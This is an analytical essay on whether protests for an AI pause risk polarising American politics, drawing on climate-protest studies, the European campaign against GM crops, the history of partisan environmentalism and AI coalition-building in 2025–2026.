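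Simpson and colleagues also note that their design favored a positive result. Participants read about the two groups minutes apart, which invites comparison. With more time in between, people may confuse the groups. A campaigner against fur farming described this in a reply to Elmore's 2023 essay. Sympathetic acquaintances had objected to "our" tactics of throwing paint on coats and freeing animals, which the campaigner's organization had never used.

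### Disruptive climate protest in Britain and Germany

Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted roads, museums and sporting events from 2022 to 2025, is a good real-world test. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) analyzed press coverage and opinion surveys over the campaign. Only 16 percent of the public had a favorable view of the group, but this dislike did not turn people against the cause. Public concern about climate change hardly moved, and 82 percent still called it an important issue, as did 74 percent of people who had voted Conservative in 2019.

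The campaign did worse at explaining itself. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted, an end to new oil and gas licenses. Over time, newspapers wrote more about the disruption and quoted the activists less. Still, coverage of the licenses tended to rise and fall with coverage of the group. A climate march in April 2023, at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, got less press attention than the group's small disruptions that month. The tactics safest for a movement's image are also the easiest to ignore. This is a problem for PauseAI US, whose San Francisco protests drew 25 to 40 people by Elmore's count.

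The party figures are more worrying. Among Labour voters, 33 percent viewed the group favorably, compared with 4 percent of Conservative voters. In May 2023 more Britons supported a ban on new licenses than opposed one. By the end of July, 42 percent thought the government was right to issue them and 27 percent thought it was wrong. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly the other way. By February 2025 average opinion was roughly back where it had started, so comparing only the 2023 and 2025 averages would not show that the parties had moved apart in between.

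Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government caused this shift, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. If so, the group didn't itself persuade voters to want more oil, but its protests may still have contributed through party cues. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", which voters could understand without knowing the group's demand. The protesters had given the government an unpopular group to tie to its opponents, and an American politician could tie PauseAI to opponents in the same way.

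*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in Germany. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, the moderate youth climate movement. After 30-day periods of heavier coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, comments became more favorable to the moderates on left-leaning sites and less favorable on right-leaning ones than coverage of Fridays for Future itself would predict. The pattern did not last over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are unusual, and coverage of Last Generation may have coincided with other events. Even so, this is direct evidence that the same protest can improve one side's attitude to a moderate group while worsening the other's.

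Mayrhofer and colleagues also suggest why experiments tend to find more harm than studies of real campaigns do. Participants in an experiment usually react to an invented group they have just learned about, while the public sees real activists repeatedly and may get used to them. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a British study, found only weak average effects from reading one article about a protest. Most people have not yet seen an AI protest, so for now their reactions may be closer to those in the experiments.

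Peaceful conduct may also do less to prevent disapproval once a cause has become partisan. *By Any Means Necessary?* (Mclaren and Walker, 2024) compared reactions to different tactics at Black Lives Matter protests. White conservatives disapproved of a peaceful march as much as of arson at a police station, according to PsyPost's *New study reveals how protest tactics impact public support*. Walker warned that the result may not apply to protests about other subjects. If it does, AI protesters have more to gain from staying peaceful now than they would if the parties divided over AI.

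### The case of genetically modified crops

The best historical case for AI protest is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Someone who had taken part in several AI protests studied it for 70 to 80 hours, surveyed six historians and published the results on the EA Forum. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and from 1999 the EU stopped approving new GM crops for about three years. The protests that won attention were often small. In one, activists dressed as superheroes occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, the largest GM company.

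This shows that the public can move toward protesters who oppose a profitable technology backed by powerful companies, but not that the protests caused the shift. Mad cow disease had frightened Europeans about their food in 1996, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made headlines a year later. The campaigners also had allies in government, including Green parties, and according to the study, the lack of such allies was the main obstacle to an AI pause. The figures for rising opposition are national averages, so they don't show whether the left and right moved together.

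The case is also awkward for PauseAI because the campaign was not always orderly. Activists blocked ships and destroyed test fields, apparently without much backlash, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The study's author advised against sabotaging AI chip production but recommended expressing anger at named companies rather than arguing about probability, reasoning that a sense of injustice mobilizes people. This advice is close to the opposite of the considerate campaign that Elmore was urged to run.

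### AI protests and the 2026 attack

Early research on AI activism has tended not to measure whether protest turns people against the cause. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) catalogues disputes over AI systems, including a hunger strike outside Anthropic by an activist who wanted the company to pause. It records the outcome of each dispute but not bystanders' opinions. In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. A case for safety guardrails that began with present harms and ended with catastrophe worked with all four groups, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). That is encouraging about the message, but people might react differently if they heard it from protesters.

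On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

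Anyone can join a public chat, and 34 messages there do not make PauseAI responsible for what one user is accused of doing, but voters may hold it responsible anyway. In Barcelona in May 2016, a riot broke out over the eviction of squatters with links to the 15-M movement, which until then had mostly protested peacefully against austerity. In surveys conducted around the riot, support for the whole movement dropped by 12 percentage points, according to Peace Science Digest. In this case a violent minority hurt the moderates, contrary to what Simpson and colleagues found in their experiments on radical tactics.

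Soon after the attack on Altman's house, Transformer found people on Reddit and Instagram joking about it and asking how to pay the suspect's bail, while people in AI safety condemned it. These commenters chose to post, so their comments aren't a reliable guide to average opinion. Nor do they show whether the attack hurt PauseAI more with one party than the other. A month later, large majorities of both parties told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, so the attack had not ended public worry about AI. But that question didn't measure whether people had come to think worse of those who protest against AI.

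## Does a broad coalition prevent partisanship or cause it?

Elmore's remedy for politicization was a "big tent", a coalition so varied that nobody could assign it to one side. *PauseAI US*, the group's profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, describes it as a coalition of Americans "of all political affiliations". Elmore has said that its members' reasons vary as much as their politics. Some fear extinction, while others are artists worried about copyright or actors worried about digital copies of themselves.

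A coalition can be broad because it includes both Democrats and Republicans who worry about AI, which makes the movement hard to label as partisan. It can also be broad because it joins many separate causes, but if those causes are all on one side of politics, the movement becomes easier to label. American environmentalism is the example that people in AI safety most often cite as a warning.

### How environmentalism became partisan

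Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts published a study of this history in 2024, and AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* contains the polling. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. That gap closed during the 1980s. Over the next two decades, Republican support fell steeply while Democratic support stayed about level. In Gallup's polls on global warming, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. The widest gap on AI in September 2026, 24 points, is already larger than Gallup's 1997 gap, though the questions are too different for a close comparison.

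Heninger traces the split to a series of alliances. In the 1980s Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research. Climate policy stayed bipartisan for the rest of the decade, and the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. After the hot, dry summer of 1988, environmental groups made climate change a priority, partly because it linked their separate campaigns on forests, energy and air pollution. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, Clinton won endorsements from groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics, such as the Sierra Club.

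Two defeats followed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units, rather than on carbon, so it would have hit nuclear and hydroelectric power too. Every exemption the administration granted encouraged another industry to ask for one, and the plan collapsed. Opposition to it helped Republicans win the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years. Then in 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto and helped save such a treaty, which Clinton signed but never sent to the Senate. Surveys before and after the public debate over Kyoto found no change in average opinion, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

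Heninger also blames "mission creep", in which environmental groups took up unrelated causes such as social justice and so became more closely tied to one party.

### Could environmentalists have avoided it?

Heninger thinks a broad coalition prevents partisanship. In his view, environmentalists' main mistake was to ally with Al Gore without also courting rising Republicans. The best evidence for this view is a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, in which seven had no significant partisan gap on climate and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other country's.

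*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a LessWrong post written as a referee's report, recommends rejecting the study. The reviewer found it plausible that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame, but saw little evidence about what environmental groups themselves did, or that Republicans would have welcomed them. The mission creep is also hard to date, so it may have followed the split. The reviewer instead proposed that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and were both strong enough to win major political representation. In this account, the split came in the 1990s because climate policies began to threaten the companies' profits then.

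The foreign evidence fits this explanation as well as it fits Heninger's. The seven countries without a gap were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and only Britain has had a large oil and gas industry. American fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. Conservative think tanks took industry money and published doubts about climate science. But most of these think tanks had no public position on climate until about 1996, and Heninger is unsure whether they led Republican politicians or followed them. So environmentalists probably had a few years in which they could have found more Republican allies, but it is much less certain that those allies would have resisted the industry.

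A pause would threaten AI companies more directly than the Montreal Protocol threatened chemical companies, which could sell substitutes for the banned gases. An AI company has no substitute for its next model.

Street protest hardly appears in Heninger's account. The people who made environmentalism partisan were mostly politicians, executives and think-tank staff. The largest environmental demonstration in American history, the first Earth Day in April 1970, drew about 20 million people at the start of the movement's most bipartisan period. Its founder, the Democratic senator Gaylord Nelson, had recruited a Republican congressman, Pete McCloskey, as co-chair. That September the Senate passed the Clean Air Act 73 to 0. Earth Day shows that a very large protest need not divide the parties when both help to lead it, though one case can't show that protest is safe.

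### What partisanship did to environmental law

The objection's third premise is that partisanship blocks policy, and Heninger's evidence for this is stronger. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* counts major federal environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and finds far more in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than before or since. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but never ratified four more that presidents signed between 1989 and 2001. Executive policy swung back and forth. Clinton signed Kyoto and George W. Bush abandoned it, then Obama joined the Paris agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump has since left again.

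A count of laws can mislead, because a movement that has already won its main laws needs fewer new ones, which is partly why Heninger included amendments. Congress has also been passing fewer laws on many subjects. But the votes show the same problem. In 2016 House Republicans voted for the environmental side 5 percent of the time and Democrats 94 percent, according to SEJ's *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*. The League of Conservation Voters, which calculated these scores, chooses which votes to count and so probably exaggerates the divide, but not by enough to account for the whole gap.

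Partisanship would hurt an AI pause more than it hurt climate policy, because one party would struggle to enact a pause alone. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Three years later, Republicans used the same procedure to cut much of the law. That procedure covers taxes and spending, so it could not easily be used to ban training AI models. PauseAI also wants an international pause, and a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, a share neither party has held since the 1960s.

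### Other worries and other causes

In the comments on his 2024 EA Forum post about why he was working for PauseAI, Joseph Miller discussed whether the movement should admit people worried about things other than extinction. He argued that most people care more about losing their jobs, so protests limited to well-informed people who agree with each other will be small. He added that insisting on the highest standards of argument might make recruitment ten times harder. Miller recognized that a large movement that misunderstood the problem could demand the wrong thing, but he thought a pause was a big enough target to make this unlikely.

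A commenter named Rudolf disagreed, saying that people overrated populist campaigns on complicated problems. Rudolf's example was environmentalism, which had won over the public and then put enormous effort into opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Rudolf was unsure whether it had done more good than harm. Rudolf thought protest works best against simple political oppression, and that sober specialists, such as the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, achieve more on technical questions. Miller accused Rudolf of status quo bias and cited the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. Miller added that PauseAI's demand was in its name, which made it harder to distort than a vague goal like "environmental justice". Miller also said PauseAI's leaders could be open about caring most about extinction and still form a coalition with artists who had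 lost work.

Miller and Rudolf argued about whether a broad movement would keep asking for the right thing, and neither said much about political parties. Miller's answer about the name does not solve the problem of partisanship, because "Pause AI" will become a Democratic slogan if everyone in the movement is a Democrat, even if they never distort it.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, proposes that AI safety organizations take no position on other issues, that their public figures keep other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties. The author accepts that AI safety has to engage in politics, since it wants regulation and treaties, but objects to "hobby politics", meaning public opinions on unrelated matters such as immigration or the Middle East, because each one makes the movement less credible to people who disagree.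 The author compares this to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth and keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. People would begin to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

One critic replied that the movement should join the left, which already wanted to restrict AI, and that keeping its distance had led safety-minded people to trust AI companies and work for them. The essay's author answered that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which contradicts the movement's central claim, and named several Republicans who had expressed concern, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis. Another commenter said that many people in AI safety see the supposedly separate causes as symptoms of one failure to coordinate. A third doubted that regulation is inherently left-wing, pointing out that supporters of Reform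 UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly split on climate action. This commenter expected AI to divide nationalists from internationalists.

Miller's position and the essay's conflict less than they seem to. Lost jobs, harm to children and the electricity used by data centers are also worries *about AI*, and people in both parties have them. Heninger found that local disputes tend to produce alliances across party lines, which suggests that campaigns against data centers could make a coalition less partisan. Immigration enforcement and racial justice are different, because Americans already divide over them by party. Keeping such issues out of a protest is difficult because the organizations that can bring people to it usually have a cause already.

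### Who marched in 2025 and 2026

PauseAI's protests were single-issue and tiny at first. Two people attended the first PauseAI UK protest in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI called its June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind's London office its biggest yet, and Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* puts the turnout at a few dozen.

In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull The Plug, a new group that a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had helped set up. Transformer estimated that the march peaked at about 300 people. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while other speakers and marchers raised corporate power, copyright and data centers' water use. Miller kept his group's demands and sign-up page separate from Pull The Plug's so that PauseAI UK's message would stay focused on future AI.

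Two more London marches followed that autumn. PauseAI's rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people, and Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug led hundreds to Downing Street on 5 December, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Both figures come from a small AI news site and are less reliable than Transformer's. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs for the December march. If Mills's figures are roughly right, PauseAI's march about extinction was larger than the march with many causes, which is some evidence against Miller's fear that a movement with a narrow message has to stay small.

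The main American coalition, Irreplaceable, leaned further to one side. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched the nonprofit in August, and on 20 October it organized a national walkout to "freeze" AI, with events in 50 cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), no more than PauseAI US used to attract there.

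Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners. A few, such as Stop the AI Race, work on AI, but most are progressive groups with other causes, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Food & Water Watch and Schools Drop ICE. None is recognizably conservative, and PauseAI is not on the list. The only politicians quoted on the page are Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The page presents the 1982 nuclear freeze campaign as a model, but that campaign's resolution in Congress had a Republican co-sponsor, Senator Mark Hatfield.

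Other organizers have built coalitions across the parties. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration has signatories from labor unions, Christian organizations, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes Humans First, a small nonpartisan group whose members include progressive and conservative activists. Despite the group's conservative members, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay attacking it, and Elon Musk echoed the essay.

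Conservative coverage of the protests could show whether conservatives see them as left-wing. In September, the conservative site Legal Insurrection covered a march outside OpenAI and Anthropic in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026). Eastman put "protests" in quotation marks and called the marchers "small but vocal". The headline and opening mock them as fake and apocalyptic, which makes them look more fringe than partisan. One article is weak evidence about conservative media as a whole, but Irreplaceable's partner list would make it easy for such outlets to call the next protest left-wing.

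### What politicians did

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. Hawley, a Republican, expressed sympathy with their concerns, but Democratic moderates did not. Leicht reports in *Press Play To Continue* that Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole premise within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First".

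Leicht calls this coalition a horseshoe because it joins the populist left to the populist right and leaves out the center. Sanders and Hawley have agreed before, for instance on capping credit card interest, without getting a law passed. A coalition can therefore include both parties and still fall well short of 60 senators. Leicht also argues that safety advocates would be among the weakest members of any coalition that did pass a pause, and that their allies would settle for a quick national ban without the international treaty, sending development abroad.

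A coalition of left and right has succeeded at least once in blocking legislation. In July 2025, after opposition from both sides, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked state AI laws. Leicht thinks this succeeded because stopping a law is easier than agreeing on one. In March, Leicht argued that a radical flank effect was impossible because no moderates were proposing a gentler version of a pause. That changed in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. This gave politicians a more moderate option than the second bill Sanders had introduced that month with Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

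In Britain, campaigners have won support across parties with a quieter approach than street protest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum post, reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI talked to parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred, from different parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. The post nevertheless argues that a mass campaign should begin with people's existing worries, and cites experiments with 10,800 people in which warnings of catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms.

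### Did protest move the parties?

The timing suggests that the broad coalition did not cause the partisan gap. The Republican lead in worry about AI had disappeared by June 2025, when even a large PauseAI protest drew only a few dozen people. The wide gaps of September 2026 came before Irreplaceable's walkout, in a month when AI researchers' warnings and the public argument over a slowdown reached far more people than any march.

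News may also have driven protest more than the reverse. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September, and Foot links these sign-ups to reports of AI agents hacking companies and to the researchers' warnings.

Candidates in both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots in the midterms, according to an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. But as the campaign began, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, announced a petition aimed at one party. *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* asked Democrats in Congress to oppose a federal override of state AI laws. The group's president said that voters were mobilizing for safeguards for children, protections for workers and limits on data centers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Transformer's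 analysis of the results found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

So far, AI industry money has not followed the fossil fuel industry's pattern of favoring one party. Transformer reported that one industry campaign fund promised to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose the rest, which is a test that does not depend on party. Leicht says in *The Flood* that heavy industry spending has led some candidates to avoid talking about AI at all. Fossil fuel companies came to favor Republicans only after climate politics had begun to divide, so AI companies could still come to favor one party.

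Protest has therefore played little visible part in the partisan shift so far, but its organizers could still reinforce that shift. Most of Irreplaceable's partners were on the left before they took up AI. Republican politicians who want their voters to distrust a pause can now point to those partners, and polls from September cannot show whether this would work.
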